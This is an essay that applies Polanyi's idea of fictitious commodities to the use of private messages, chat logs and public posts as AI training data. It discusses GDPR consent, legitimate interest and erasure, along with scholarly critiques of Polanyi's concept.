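# Polanyi's fictitious commodities and the regulation of personal conversations as AI training data

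## Polanyi's account of labour, land and money, and how conversations reach a model

A fictitious commodity is something people buy and sell as if someone had produced it for sale, although nobody did. In *The Great Transformation*, the economic historian Karl Polanyi (1944) applied the term to labour, land and money. He thought that a society that left all three entirely to the market would not survive, and that nineteenth-century Europe survived only because people kept passing laws and setting up institutions that restrained the market. He called these laws and institutions the countermovement, and used "double movement" for the spread of markets and the countermovement together.

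Polanyi's book is about mills, wheat and gold, but it bears on AI because companies now train generative models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, partly on things that people wrote to one another. This material includes social data, which is the posts, comments and answers that people publish on shared platforms, and conversational data, which is private messages, emails and logs of what people type to a chatbot. Very few of these people wrote with a sale in mind, but what they wrote now has a price. Scholars disagree about whether that makes it a fourth fictitious commodity. Data differs from land in at least one way, since a company can copy it without taking it from anyone. Judging whether the concept fits, and whether this difference matters, requires the details of Polanyi's argument. The popular summary, that markets do damage and regulation repairs it, omits most of what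 a regulator could use.

### What makes a commodity fictitious

Polanyi begins his argument in chapter 6 by defining a commodity narrowly, as an object "produced for sale on the market", and a market as any actual contact between buyers and sellers. Something with a price is a commodity only if it was made to be sold, as a baker's loaf is.

Polanyi argues that labour, land and money are not produced for sale. Labour is a name for what human beings do in the course of living, and people are not born to meet a demand for mill workers. Land is a name for nature, which nobody made. Money, in his account, is a token of purchasing power created through banks and state finance. His claim about money is the hardest to accept, because gold miners do produce for sale, and gold was money for much of the period. His answer rests almost entirely on what happens to businesses when gold is the only money,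 rather than on where gold comes from.

Labour, land and money were all really traded. Workers sold their time for wages, owners let fields for rent, and supply and demand moved the prices. The fiction was the assumption that these markets could run like the market for bread. Lawmakers who accept it see any custom or statute that stops wages from falling as an obstruction, because the price of labour has to move freely for the rest of the system to balance.

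This was a recent way of thinking. Early in the same chapter, *The Self-Regulating Market and the Fictitious Commodities*, Polanyi described how guilds and towns once fixed wages, the number of apprentices and the terms of a craft. Land carried military, judicial and political duties, and law and custom determined who could hold it. Neither England nor France even discussed a free labour market before the 1790s.

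Polanyi attributed the change to machinery. A merchant who handed out wool to cottagers and collected the cloth risked little, because if supplies failed he could stop and leave the cottagers without work. A mill owner who had invested heavily in machines could not afford to stop. The machines were profitable only if workers, raw materials and credit kept arriving, and in a commercial society a steady supply depended on all three always being for sale.

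Polanyi expected markets in labour, land and money to do harm because nobody can separate these things from others that matter, a point his definition leaves out. An employer who overworks labour power, or leaves it idle, does the same to the person who supplies it, and a person without the shelter of family, custom and neighbourhood may not survive long. Buyers who treat land purely as an input foul the rivers, wreck the neighbourhoods and eventually reduce the country's capacity to feed itself. A money supply that follows the market ruins businesses, however well they are run, through shortages and gluts, which Polanyi compared to floods and droughts.

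It is useful to separate the definition of a fictitious commodity from the harm that selling one can cause, which Polanyi did not always do. Driftwood, for example, is not produced for sale, yet people can gather and sell it without endangering society. The fact that something was not produced for sale shows that the usual assumptions about markets may not hold for it. Justifying a law also requires knowing what is attached to the thing sold and who suffers when a buyer ignores it.

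Polanyi also acknowledged that trade unions, factory laws and unemployment insurance interfered with supply and demand. He was impatient with defenders of these measures who denied this, because measures that left the labour market exactly as before would have failed to protect workers. The free-market economist Ludwig von Mises had argued that unemployed workers would eventually find jobs if they lowered their demands and changed their homes and trades as the market required. Polanyi thought Mises was right, but he objected to a life of unstable earnings, no professional standards, and complete dependence on the whims of buyers.

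### Factory laws, tariffs and central banks

In chapter 11, Polanyi matched each fictitious commodity to its own protection: factory legislation and social laws for labour, land laws and agrarian tariffs for land, and central banking for money.

Parliament stated in the opening lines of the *Factories Act 1833* that children and young people in mills were working hours "longer than is desirable", given their health and education. The Peel Web, a history website, lists the limits that followed. The 1833 Act barred children under nine from textile factories, except silk mills, and limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day and 48 a week. Four paid inspectors were to enforce these limits. In 1844 Parliament set a maximum of twelve hours a day for women and for young people aged 13 to 18, and in 1847 it cut that to ten.

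The ten-hour limit bound the worker as well as the mill owner. A woman who wanted to work an eleventh hour for extra pay could not lawfully agree to do so. The limit was non-waivable, meaning that it applied even if the person it protected agreed to give it up. If workers could sign the limit away, an owner could make signing a condition of the job, and anyone who refused would lose the job to someone who signed.

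Parliament had stated the same idea more plainly five years earlier, for mines rather than mills. Under the *Mines and Collieries Act 1842*, no owner could employ a woman or girl in a mine, and any apprenticeship or other contract that bound her to work in one was to be "absolutely void". The obvious objection is that women who needed the wages lost them and had no vote on the matter. A limit that nobody can waive always overrides someone who would have preferred the bargain, so it can be justified only if more people would otherwise have been forced into it.

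The workers had help in winning these laws. Polanyi credited the Ten Hours Bill to "enlightened reactionaries", landowners and churchmen who sympathised with the mill hands and also feared that the mill owners' demand for cheap food would eat into rents and tithes. He saw no contradiction between these motives. He argued that a group gets its way when its own interest coincides with something the wider society needs, and that it usually takes more than its fair share of the proceeds.

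Land needed several kinds of protection. From the 1870s English lawmakers restricted freedom of contract to shield tenants and slum-dwellers, and tried to provide healthier housing and allotments. Railways and steamships opened up better soil overseas, contrary to the economist David Ricardo's axiom that people settle the most fertile land first. Cheap grain poured into Europe, and governments in Central Europe put duties on it to keep their peasants in business. Polanyi defended the duties as more than a favour to farmers, because cleared fields, buildings and roads take generations to build, and a country cannot abandon them in a bad decade and start again somewhere else. The duties made food more expensive for townspeople. Austria kept its grain duties after the First World War even though it depended heavily on imports.

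European trade also upset the societies of peoples under colonial rule. A tariff would have helped, but they had no government that answered to them and could impose one. Polanyi read the revolt against imperialism as largely an attempt to get such a government. This is an important qualification to the double movement, which can otherwise sound automatic. The colonies needed protection at least as much as Prussia did, but they did not get it.

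Suppose gold is the only money and output grows faster than the gold supply. Prices fall because each unit of gold has to pay for more goods. A manufacturer then sells its goods for less, while earlier contracts keep wages and other costs fixed, so even a sound firm can go bankrupt. On Polanyi's account, the harm comes from prices falling, not from their being low. Countries could print paper money for use at home, but foreigners would not accept it, so foreign trade still depended on gold.

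Central banks eased the conflict by managing credit. If gold flowed abroad to pay for imported food, the bank could cover a brief shortage with short-term loans. In a longer shortage it raised its interest rate, which spread a mild fall in prices across the whole economy. Otherwise, a severe fall would have hit whichever firms happened to be exposed. Polanyi emphasized this example because it showed capitalists themselves seeking protection from the market in money, which was a reply to critics who suspected that talk of protecting "man" and "nature" was sentimental or a cover for vested interests.

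### "Laissez-faire was planned; planning was not"

That line comes from chapter 12. Polanyi argued that governments had to work extremely hard to bring about laissez-faire, the policy of leaving markets alone. This contradicts the usual story, in which free markets develop by themselves and governments then interfere.

Polanyi took his examples from England. Parliament passed countless complicated enclosure laws to turn land that villagers had used in common into property that an owner could fence and improve. In 1834 it passed a new Poor Law. Until then, parishes had supported many poor people in their own homes, in some places by topping up their wages. The new law withdrew much of that help and offered the workhouse, which was so shameful that many of the needy stayed away, so people took whatever wages they could get. Polanyi doubted that modern history had seen a more ruthless social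 reform. The law also required a central authority to supervise the parishes more closely than anyone had since the reign of Elizabeth I. Followers of the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who set out to create a free market for the general happiness, built a large bureaucracy to do it.

For the second half of the line he used an unwilling witness. Herbert Spencer, a philosopher who detested state interference, published a list in 1884 of restrictive acts that he thought Liberals had passed in betrayal of their own principles. The entries for 1860 to 1863 include:

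- local analysts to test food and drink, and inspectors for gas works
- a penalty for employing boys under twelve in mines if they neither attended school nor could read or write
- powers to enforce vaccination
- a ban on coal mines with a single shaft
- a law against sending children up narrow chimneys
- powers for localities to tax residents for public libraries.

Spencer took the list as proof of a drift toward collectivism. Polanyi thought the same entries showed people dealing with one problem at a time, such as coal mines with only one shaft and so no second way out. The politicians who gave London a fire brigade did not think they were voting against economic liberalism, and most of them opposed all forms of socialism.

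The liberal reading starts from the same facts as Polanyi's. Spencer, Mises and the American writers William Graham Sumner and Walter Lippmann described how restrictions followed the spread of markets, but they thought the restrictions were the mistake. In their view, impatient and short-sighted people, helped by unions, landowners and would-be monopolists, wrecked a system that would otherwise have solved its own difficulties. They argued that unemployment benefit keeps some people out of work, tariffs shrink trade and public works compete with private firms, and that critics then blame the market for the results. Polanyi recognised that this argument is hard to refute, because nobody ever applied the free market completely and its defenders can always blame a failure on the part that was missing.

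Polanyi replied that the restrictions were too varied for a common plan to explain. Some came without any change in opinion. In 1897, Parliament made employers the insurers of their workers against accidents, after years of insisting that employers owed workers no more than they owed strangers. Governments with almost nothing else in common passed nearly the same laws. Germany introduced workmen's compensation in 1879, Austria in 1887 and France in 1899. In Vienna, an anti-socialist Catholic mayor brought public utilities under city control, as a Protestant capitalist had done in Birmingham. Liberals also called for restrictions when it suited the market, such as those against unions and cartels that used their freedom of contract to fix wages or prices.

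This refutes the claim of a conspiracy, but it does much less to refute the claim that protection was a mistake. Lawmakers in four countries can make the same error without consulting one another, especially if voters everywhere dislike the same short-term pain. The countries were also less independent than the comparison assumes, and countries that copy others are likely to have similar laws. In chapter 14, Polanyi himself wrote that the Continent had been able to adjust to industry thanks almost exclusively to its imitation of English methods of social protection.

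A second weakness is that Polanyi tended to treat the existence of a restriction as evidence of the danger behind it. The danger is often easy to see, as with the chimneys, but judging whether a particular protection was needed, or was the right one, requires examining that protection and not just the general pattern.

### When protection fails

Polanyi did not think protection always helped, and his main example was Speenhamland. On 6 May 1795, when bread was scarce and expensive, the magistrates of Berkshire met at an inn in Speenhamland and agreed to top up the incomes of the poor on a scale that rose with the price of bread. When a gallon loaf cost one shilling, a labourer was to have three shillings a week, from wages or the parish, plus one shilling and sixpence each for his wife and every other member of the family. Other counties adopted the idea, and Polanyi believed it became the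 rule over most of the countryside until 1834.

Polanyi thought the guarantee's results were ghastly. An employer could cut wages and let the parish make up the difference. A labourer earned the same total whether he worked well or badly, so he had no reason to please the employer. Productivity fell, then wages, and independent workers became paupers. He thought the guarantee became a trap because a second set of laws banned trade unions. If labourers had been free to organise, it might have raised their wages.

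Most of this story appears to be wrong. *In the Shadow of Speenhamland* (Block and Somers, 2003) reviews forty years of later research on the English poor laws. Few parishes seem to have used the bread scale for long. One study of sixteen parishes in Berkshire itself found none that used it in the period up to 1834. Another, of more than seven hundred parishes in Essex, Kent and Sussex, found that relief spending rose and fell with the price of wheat in much the same way whether or not a parish had adopted the scale. Spending dropped almost at once when bread got cheaper, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that relief had made people permanently dependent.

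The figures do not show a collapse in productivity either. Wheat output more than doubled between 1811 and 1834, by one estimate, while the number of men working in English agriculture grew by only about 8 per cent between 1811 and 1831. The workforce figures for the south-eastern counties, where relief was highest, are close to guesswork, so the exact gain is uncertain, but errors in them are unlikely to mask a collapse. Farm wages rose until about 1812, fell sharply after the Napoleonic Wars and then partly recovered, during years when prices were falling. Block and Somers also doubt that farmers could have cut wages at will, since they competed for good workers, who could often walk to a job in the next parish.

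The countryside was in distress, but they offer a different cause. After the wars Britain returned its currency to gold at the pre-war rate, which led to years of tight credit and falling prices. Farmers cut their workforces and bought threshing machines. Rural crafts were dying out, and enclosure had taken away the land on which families kept animals. Relief made up around 8 per cent of income for families in the low-wage farming areas between 1821 and 1840. It softened the decline but did not cause it.

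Polanyi had taken the older story from the Royal Commission of 1834, whose evidence was largely anecdotes from local officials, most of them clergy. The labour historian G. D. H. Cole read half of his manuscript in 1943 and warned him by letter that he was treating Speenhamland as far more widespread than it was, but the text had already gone to the publisher. The mistake later reached Richard Nixon's White House, where an adviser circulated extracts from the book as a warning against a guaranteed income for poor families. Nixon had his staff look into whether the history was sound.

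The correction helps Polanyi's wider theory more than it hurts it. If Block and Somers are right, much of the misery he blamed on a protection for labour came from the gold standard, and so from treating money as a commodity, as his own chapter on money would lead us to expect. But he loses Speenhamland as his best evidence that a well-meant protection can ruin the people it covers. That may still happen, and his point about unions, that a guarantee is worth more to people who can bargain, is sensible.

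His other, much larger warning concerned the 1920s. A market system depends on prices and wages that move, and protection interfered with both. So the countermovement saved society but also impaired the economy that society depended on. By then most countries had something close to universal suffrage. Workers were strong in parliaments and owners in industry, and Polanyi described each side turning its position into a fortress. Legislatures intervened in business with little regard for what it needed, and industrialists undermined elected governments, until neither politics nor the economy could function. He wrote that fascism came out of this "perilous deadlock" and got the economy moving again by destroying democratic institutions.

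Polanyi relied too heavily on this argument to explain fascism. He insisted that neither the First World War nor the Treaty of Versailles was the cause, then conceded a few pages later that fascists in Germany and Italy could take power only because they had national grievances to exploit. The narrower observation is more convincing. A protection that stops an industry from working, without offering it an alternative, makes enemies who may eventually remove the protection and much else.

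### How conversations become training data

A large language model is a program that produces text by predicting which word is likely to come next. Training uses data to adjust the model's parameters, the many numbers that determine its predictions, so the data shapes its later output. Training normally happens in stages, and people's words can be used in each.

Pretraining comes first and uses by far the most text. According to *Large language models and data protection*, an August 2024 explainer by the campaign group Privacy International, developers use bots to download whatever they can reach, including news sites, blogs and social media. They also use ready-made collections of scraped pages, such as Common Crawl. A 2011 forum post about somebody's divorce can end up in the training data. Its author had no particular reason to expect this and will probably never find out, because most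 large developers do not disclose what they train on.

Some of the text now comes through contracts. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas (2025), in *The Economics of AI Training Data*, documented deals for training data between 2020 and 2025, some worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Pricing ranged from per-unit licences to commissioned data. Most of the deals paid nothing to the people who created the material. The seller is usually whoever holds the material, which for social data means the platform.

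The next step is fine-tuning, in which the developer trains the model further on a smaller set of examples of how it should behave, such as questions with good answers. Chatbot logs are useful here because they record what users really ask and where the model fails. Private messages are also useful if the aim is a program that chats like a friend. The makers of the South Korean chatbot Iruda used such messages.

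In the human-rating stage, people compare several answers to the same prompt and choose the one they prefer, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like it. Users give a rating whenever they press a thumbs-up button, and paid reviewers rate answers in bulk. If the prompts come from real chats, a stranger may be reading what somebody typed in confidence.

Private messages are not on the open web, so scrapers do not normally find them. They reach a model when a company that holds them uses them or passes them on, or when someone pastes them into a chatbot. A person who pastes in a sister's email to get help answering it hands over the sister's words as well. Privacy International warns that models can repeat personal details more or less unchanged, whether the details were scraped or typed in by a user.

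### Consent, legitimate interest, objection and erasure

The European Union's main law on the subject is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), described here as adopted in 2016. It covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, which includes most private messages and a large share of public posts. A company needs a lawful basis to process personal data, whether by collecting it, storing it or training on it. The two most important bases for AI training are consent and legitimate interest.

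Consent has to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Silence or a pre-ticked box does not count, and a person can withdraw consent at any time. A chatbot company can ask its own users for consent, but it cannot realistically ask everyone who ever posted on a forum, and a user cannot consent for a sister whose email appears in the conversation. With the ten-hour day, Parliament took the decision away from individual workers, on the theory that they were in no position to refuse longer hours. Consent rules instead leave the decision with the individual and try to make sure that refusing is possible.

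Legitimate interest allows a company to process personal data without asking for consent if it passes a three-part test. The company must have a genuine and lawful interest, which may be commercial. The processing must be necessary for that interest, so a company that could achieve the same purpose with less personal data, or none, fails the test. Finally, the interests, rights and freedoms of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest. That balance depends partly on what they could reasonably have expected when they handed over the data.

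Privacy International, an advocacy group, argues that legitimate interest is the only legal basis that could apply to training language models. It says indiscriminate scraping does not meet that basis, partly because hardly anyone before 2022 could have expected their posts to be used this way. A developer would answer that the interest is substantial and that any single post has a negligible effect on the model. The claim that no other basis could apply is persuasive for scraped text, but less so for chat logs, because the company could ask users directly for consent.

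When a company relies on legitimate interest, people have a right to object on grounds relating to their own situation. The company must then stop unless it can show compelling reasons that override the objection. In practice, many services offer a setting that anyone can switch off without giving a reason. Both arrangements are opt-outs, meaning that the company uses the data unless the person objects, so their value depends on whether people know about that use.

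The right to erasure lets a person have data deleted if the company no longer needs it, the person has withdrawn consent and no other legal basis applies, an objection has succeeded, or the processing was unlawful. Legislators wrote this right with records in mind. A message in a training set is a record, and an engineer can find and delete it. But a model already trained on the sister's email has no entry for it, only a vast number of parameters that the email and the rest of the training data each changed slightly. Privacy International reports that AI companies struggle to comply with people's existing data rights because of how these models work.

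## Whether personal conversation meets Polanyi's definition

The GDPR protects a private message because it relates to an identifiable person, whether or not anyone sells it. Whether the message is a fictitious commodity in Polanyi's sense depends on other facts. His chapter *The Self-Regulating Market and the Fictitious Commodities* makes three claims about labour that can serve as tests: nobody produces it for sale, nobody can detach it from the rest of life or store it, and anyone who uses it also affects the person who supplies it.

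Suppose a woman texts a friend that a scan has found a tumour, that treatment starts on Monday and that she has not told her children. The messaging company keeps a copy and later trains a chatbot on it. Two useful comparisons are a public post in which she describes her treatment and a dialogue about a tumour that an AI developer pays a contractor to invent.

### Production for sale

The text message clearly meets Polanyi's definition of a fictitious commodity, because she wrote it out of fear or because she needed a lift to the hospital, not to sell it. Jung extends this to most talk with friends and family in *Digital capitalism is a mine not a cloud*, an essay for the Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy group. According to Jung, people do not talk in order to produce data, and companies later turn their talk into a commodity by extracting and aggregating it. The contractor's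 dialogue clearly does not meet the definition, because nobody would have written it without the fee.

Public posts are harder to classify. Most people who post about an illness want advice or company, but some earn money from advertisements beside their posts, and a few make a living that way. They sell their readers' attention to advertisers, and may never have thought of selling the text to an AI developer. Polanyi did not say whether producing something for one market counts as producing it for another.

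The message also differs from the record of it. The woman wrote the message, but the company built the servers, kept the copy and perhaps stripped out the names. A company that logs conversations to train on them has arguably produced those logs for a commercial purpose. Couldry and Mejias (2019), in *Making data colonialism liveable*, make a related objection to the slogan that data is the new oil. Oil lies in the ground whether or not anyone drills for it, whereas data about people's lives exists only because someone arranged to collect it. Couldry and Mejias are right about the record, so a Polanyian argument has to rest on the conversation. Labour is similar, since the effort is the worker's even though the employer draws up the shifts and timesheets.

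### Detachment and storage

Polanyi wrote that labour cannot "be detached from the rest of life, be stored or mobilized". A mill owner could not store working hours in spring for use in autumn, because the worker had to be present and any hour that nobody hired was lost.

By contrast, the company can keep the message for ten years, copy it to another country, and train on it while the woman is asleep or after her death. On a plain reading, conversation does not meet Polanyi's definition, and neither do the post and the dialogue.

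It is less clear how much this matters, because Polanyi made the claim only about labour. Banknotes can be stored, yet he still counted money as a fictitious commodity. It is better to read the passage as one reason why labour is especially dangerous to trade than as a condition that every fictitious commodity must meet. That reason does not apply to the message. A company that wants the woman's words does not need the woman herself, so it cannot overwork her or make her move to another town.

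Storage creates a different problem, because people can read the words without knowing what the speakers understood. An engineer who opens the file doesn't know, as her friend does, that the children are not to hear about the tumour yet. Under the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's principle of contextual integrity, information should move only in ways that suit the setting in which people shared it. The legal scholar Julie Cohen has proposed a stricter principle, "semantic discontinuity", which, as Couldry and Mejias explain it, would limit how far companies can combine separate sets of data to draw conclusions that people never agreed to. Couldry and Mejias doubt that it could easily become law, since companies collect data in order to combine it.

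Storage also allows messages to be used long after they are written. A mill hand in 1840 could see how the owner was using her time, but someone who sent a message in 2012 could not have known that a company might one day train a chatbot on it.

### Harm to the person it comes from

Polanyi warned that idleness as well as overwork harms the bearer of labour power. The warning about idleness does not apply to personal conversations, because a person loses nothing when no developer wants her messages, whereas an unemployed worker suffers when nobody buys his labour.

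Training on her message usually changes the model's parameters very slightly, and she never notices. Using the message harms her if a human reviewer recognises her, the model repeats the details to a stranger, or an employer finds out. In those cases the comparison with labour is a good one, because the message is still about her tumour after she sends it, whereas a baker is unaffected by what a customer does with a loaf.

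A second kind of harm can occur without a leak. If people come to think that companies train on their private messages, they may write less frankly or put off confiding in anyone. This is closer to what Polanyi had in mind when he wrote about people losing the "protective covering of cultural institutions". It remains speculative without evidence that people do become more guarded, and the concept of a fictitious commodity cannot provide that evidence.

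The public post carries less risk because she chose to let strangers read about her treatment, though a model might output details from a post that everyone had forgotten. The contractor's dialogue has no patient to expose, but its writer may still suffer from low pay or distressing material. Jung describes workers in the Philippines and India who review videos of beheadings and child abuse for social media companies, and warns that the trauma may lead them to attempt suicide. This serious harm comes from the sale of their labour, so the factory laws are the better model for dealing with it. The dialogue itself resembles cotton cloth, an ordinary commodity made with labour.

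### Behaviour, data and knowledge as the fourth

Several writers have added to Polanyi's list, and they disagree about what to add. The best known is Shoshana Zuboff, the author of *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*. In *Shoshana Zuboff*, an interview with the British innovation foundation Nesta, she called Polanyi's three "commodity fictions" crucial mental inventions that turned human life into labour and nature into real estate. *We are surveillance capital stock* (Ivakhiv, 2020) summarises her own addition as behaviour, which companies extract from the social relations and moral obligations that used to surround it.

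Zuboff argues that companies claim human experience as free raw material. They use some of it to improve their services and the rest to predict what people will do, and they sell those predictions. This describes an advertising business well but fits the chatbot less well, because a developer that trains on the woman's message wants her phrasing and her friend's reply, and doesn't need to predict anything about her.

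Marshall (2026), in *On the Modern Problems of The Great Transformation*, an essay for the Marxist magazine *Cosmonaut*, names data as the fourth fictitious commodity. He compares it with land because capital created neither. Data, he argues, is a record of how people live and deal with one another, and selling it turns human sociality into a "tradable mineral deposit". The distinction between a message and its record counts against this argument, since companies do create the record. Most of his evidence is also about companies' power rather than the nature of data. He reports that Uber kept about 30 per cent of what passengers paid for rides in late 2025, and he treats such fees as rent on the data that connects passengers with drivers. A high fee shows that Uber has power over its drivers, but a railway with no competitors could charge as much without any data. The woman's text is a better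 example for his argument than Uber's fees.

In *Knowledge as a fictitious commodity* (2020), the political theorist Antonino Palumbo argues that governments and firms commodify knowledge by creating intellectual property rights over cultural resources and by using software to break professional and managerial work into standard routines. He connects the second method with "digital Taylorism", named after Frederick Taylor, who timed factory workers' movements. A nurse's answers to strangers' questions about chemotherapy on a forum fit this account, because a model trained on thousands of such answers can produce similar ones. The text message to the friend is about one woman and contains very little about medicine, so it does not fit.

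Palumbo reads Polanyi as making two related arguments, one about the definition of a fictitious commodity and one about the harmful side effects of commodification. One can apply to a text without the other. A cheerful public post about a holiday, for example, was probably not written for sale, but it is hard to see whom a developer harms by training on it.

### The asset objection

In 2020, Gernot Grabher and Jonas König argued for a version of the fourth-commodity view, in which digital platforms turn data into a commodity much as factories did with labour. Critics asked what the label "fictitious commodity" added, and Grabher largely gave it up in *Enclosure 4.0* (2021).

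One of his reasons is that data is an asset. A commodity's value appears in its price when somebody sells it, whereas an asset's value lies in the income its owner expects from keeping it. Grabher's example is the data broker Acxiom, which keeps its data and sells products made from it, such as descriptions of groups of consumers. Similarly, if the messaging company trains its own chatbot on the woman's message and charges for the chatbot, it earns income from the message without selling it.

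Grabher's description of the business is accurate, but it does not distinguish data from the things on Polanyi's list. Land is also an asset. A landlord can keep a field for generations and live on the rent, and a buyer pays for the field according to the rent it should bring. Workers, too, hire out their labour rather than sell themselves. If assets could not be fictitious commodities, land would not qualify, though it is one of Polanyi's best examples. Grabher's point is stronger as a warning to lawmakers, because a law that covered only sales of data would miss a company that trains on its own users' messages.

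Grabher's other reason comes from the sociologist Michael Burawoy, who stressed that a fictitious commodity is something an unregulated market would destroy. Unrestrained buyers can ruin soil and people. Grabher argues that data is different because one company can use it without leaving less for another.

Grabher shows that the market will not use up the data, but he does not show that the people it comes from are safe. Polanyi was worried about harm to the worker, not damage to an hour of work. The fair comparison is therefore between the worker and the woman, who may have lost a job because of a message even if it survives a million copies in perfect condition.

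### How law supplies the raw material

Polanyi thought that markets in labour and land needed a great deal of legislation, and Cohen makes a comparable argument about data. According to Couldry and Mejias, she argues that legal reasoning frames data as ownerless, and that new notions of privacy and property then justify taking it. If nobody owns the record of a message, the company that collects it has not robbed anyone. The company can then use passwords and contracts to keep competitors from getting the record, but the woman has no comparable way to keep it from the company, except by not sending the message.

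Couldry and Mejias call this data colonialism and insist they do not mean it as a metaphor. They argue that it opens human life to capital as an input, much as conquest once opened up land and other resources. The reasoning is strikingly similar, but colonised peoples lost the land itself, usually by force, while the woman still has her message and her friend. The comparison explains how taking can come to look normal, but it is a poor guide to how much people have lost.

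At least in Europe, Cohen's account also describes an assumption by companies more than settled law. *Competing Legal Futures* (Giraudo, Fosch-Villaronga and Malgieri, 2024) calls this a "commodification bet". Firms built businesses on personal data while its status as a tradable good was uncertain, betting that the law would eventually accept the practice. European courts and regulators have since rejected part of that bet. Giraudo and colleagues think AI companies are now making a larger one, and that some have already lost. They mention Replika, a "virtual friendship" chatbot that Italy's data protection authority stopped from processing Italian users' data in 2023.

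In *Contested Commodities* (1996), the legal scholar Margaret Jane Radin treated commodification as a matter of degree, which avoids having to class something as either a commodity or not. Labour, for example, is only partly a commodity, because people sell it under safety rules and minimum wages. A law could treat messages the same way by letting a company store and search them for the user while forbidding it to train on them. The European Union already treats data protection as a fundamental right, but its Data Governance Act and Data Act are partly meant to build markets in data. Radin's scale describes this mixture better than Polanyi's two categories do. But a regulator who accepts that messages can be partly commodified still has to decide how far to allow this, which requires some account of the harm.

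### Hodgson's objection

The economist Geoffrey Hodgson makes the most damaging criticism of the definition in *Karl Polanyi on Economy and Society* (2016). Polanyi never explained what it means to produce something, or whether the producer has to intend to sell it. Hodgson's best guess is that the producer does. But then land reclaimed for sale would be a genuine commodity, and so would children whom slave owners forced enslaved people to have for sale. The concept of a fictitious commodity, which was meant to condemn treating human beings as merchandise, would exclude the worst case of it.

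Dropping the requirement of intention creates a different problem. Jung gives oil and wheat as examples of ordinary commodities, in contrast to land. Nobody made oil, so it can be an ordinary commodity only if extracting something for sale counts as producing it. By that standard, a company that scrapes forum posts and sells the collection has produced them for sale, so the posts are ordinary commodities rather than fictitious ones.

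In *The Muddled Mystique of Karl Polanyi* (2016), Hodgson also accuses Polanyi of contradicting himself by stating that labour is obviously not a commodity and later that it "had to be made a commodity". This is a little uncharitable. Polanyi seems to have used the word both for things made to be sold and for things that people treat that way, and a passage from 1977 that Hodgson quotes comes close to stating this distinction. The writing is careless, but a reader can usually tell which sense Polanyi meant.

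Hodgson's better point is that a definition cannot explain a harm, so someone still has to trace its cause. Burlamaqui (2025), in *Getting Polanyi Right*, accepts Hodgson's criticisms and suggests that Polanyi confused the claim that societies must not leave land, labour and money to unregulated markets with the claim that these things cannot be commodities. Burlamaqui keeps only the first claim. People trade rights to use and transfer land every day, and the real dispute is over the rules for doing so.

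Hodgson does keep a useful part of the "produced for sale" criterion. The number of people or acres in the world does not respond to the market as the number of loaves does, although the amount of labour or land that people offer for hire at any moment does respond to price. The same distinction applies well to conversation. The woman would not have sent her friend more messages about the tumour because AI developers were paying more for text, but the messaging company might keep messages longer or redesign the app to coax more out of its users. A higher price therefore increases the amount of conversation collected, but not the amount of friendship. The supply of the contractor's dialogues does respond to price, since a developer who pays double can expect more of them.

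### Fraser's alternative

The philosopher Nancy Fraser keeps Polanyi's link between commodification and crisis but changes the explanation. In *Can society be commodities all the way down?*, she argues that the fault lies in a market that undermines the conditions it depends on, rather than in the nature of what is sold. Employers need workers whom somebody has raised, taught and nursed through illness. If paid work leaves no time for this, employers eventually damage their own supply of labour. This explanation does not depend on whether labour has an original nature that the market violates, so it can still include slavery and does not require a definition of "produced".

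Chalmers (2013), in *A New Critical Theory of Crisis?*, reports a lecture in which Fraser distinguished three strands of modern crisis: ecological, financial, and one concerning social reproduction, which is the work of raising and caring for people and holding communities together. Private conversation is part of social reproduction. Friends can drive someone with a tumour to the hospital or collect their children from school only if they know about the illness. If people stopped confiding in each other because companies were training on their messages, the market would be damaging something that everybody relies on. AI developers would also suffer, because guarded messages make poorer training data.

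As Grabher recounts, Fraser also objects to Polanyi's picture of a cold economy wearing away a warm society, because societies have their own sexism and racism and markets have freed some people from them. The same caution applies to private conversation, because people keep secrets out of kindness to friends but sometimes also to hide violence in their families. A law therefore shouldn't aim to restore conversation to whatever it was before the internet.

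Fraser's version gives good grounds for protecting a practice that many people share, but much weaker grounds for protecting one person. Suppose a chatbot reveals the woman's illness to her employer and she loses her job, but everyone else goes on texting as before. She has been harmed even though no market has undermined its own conditions. Polanyi's remarks about the bearer of labour power give better grounds for protecting her.

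Private conversation clearly satisfies the definition Polanyi wrote down, but so does driftwood, so that definition is of little use to a regulator. Conversation is not fully like labour, because a company can store it and use it without the speaker. It would satisfy Fraser's version if training made people noticeably less willing to confide in one another, which is an empirical question. The version about harm to the bearer is the most useful, but only some text and some uses meet it. The message about the tumour qualifies as long as someone could connect it with the woman and use it in a way that affects her. Her public post qualifies less often, and the contractor's invented patient never does. It makes no difference whether the company sells the message or keeps it for its own chatbot.

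## What changes when the thing sold can be copied

When a mill owner hired an hour of a weaver's time, no other mill could have that hour, and the weaver could not spend it at home. Economists call such a good rival, because one party's use leaves less for everyone else. A field is also rival, since a farmer who plants it with wheat cannot grow barley there until after the harvest. A chat log is non-rival, because ten developers can each train a model on it and the person who wrote it still has the full text.

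A good is excludable if its holder can stop people from using it without permission. A fence makes a field excludable, and a password does the same for messages on a server. Purtova and van Maanen (2022), in *Thinking of data as an economic good*, found that scholars disagree about which type of good data is. Some call it a public good, which is non-rival and hard to exclude people from. Others call it a club good, which is non-rival but excludable, or a common-pool resource, which is hard to exclude people from and is depleted by use. Part of the disagreement disappears once we specify where the data is. A post on an open forum is close to a public good until the platform blocks scrapers. A private message on a company's server is a club good because the company controls who can access it.

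The owner of data can keep others from using it only until a copy gets out, which is why Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe data as only partially excludable. Copying complicates even an honest sale. A buyer cannot judge a dataset without examining it, but unlike someone inspecting a field, a buyer who has examined all of the data may no longer need to pay for it.

### Limits on use, and taking the thing back

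The ten-hour day worked because labour is rival, meaning that an hour spent in the mill cannot also be spent elsewhere. Any hour the mill was not allowed to use went back to the worker, who could sleep or look after her children. If a law let each company train only one model on any given message, the writer would get nothing back, because training never took any of her time. The company would lose little, since it can run a single trained model for millions of users at once.

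A limit can still help if it addresses what exposes people. Each additional company that holds a message is another place it can leak from, so limiting the number of holders reduces the risk. Requiring companies to delete messages after a month also reduces it, provided that nobody has trained on them or passed them on by then. Parliament could regulate mill work by limiting hours because long hours wore the mill hands out. A regulator of messages would do better to limit how many companies hold them, for what purposes and for how many months.

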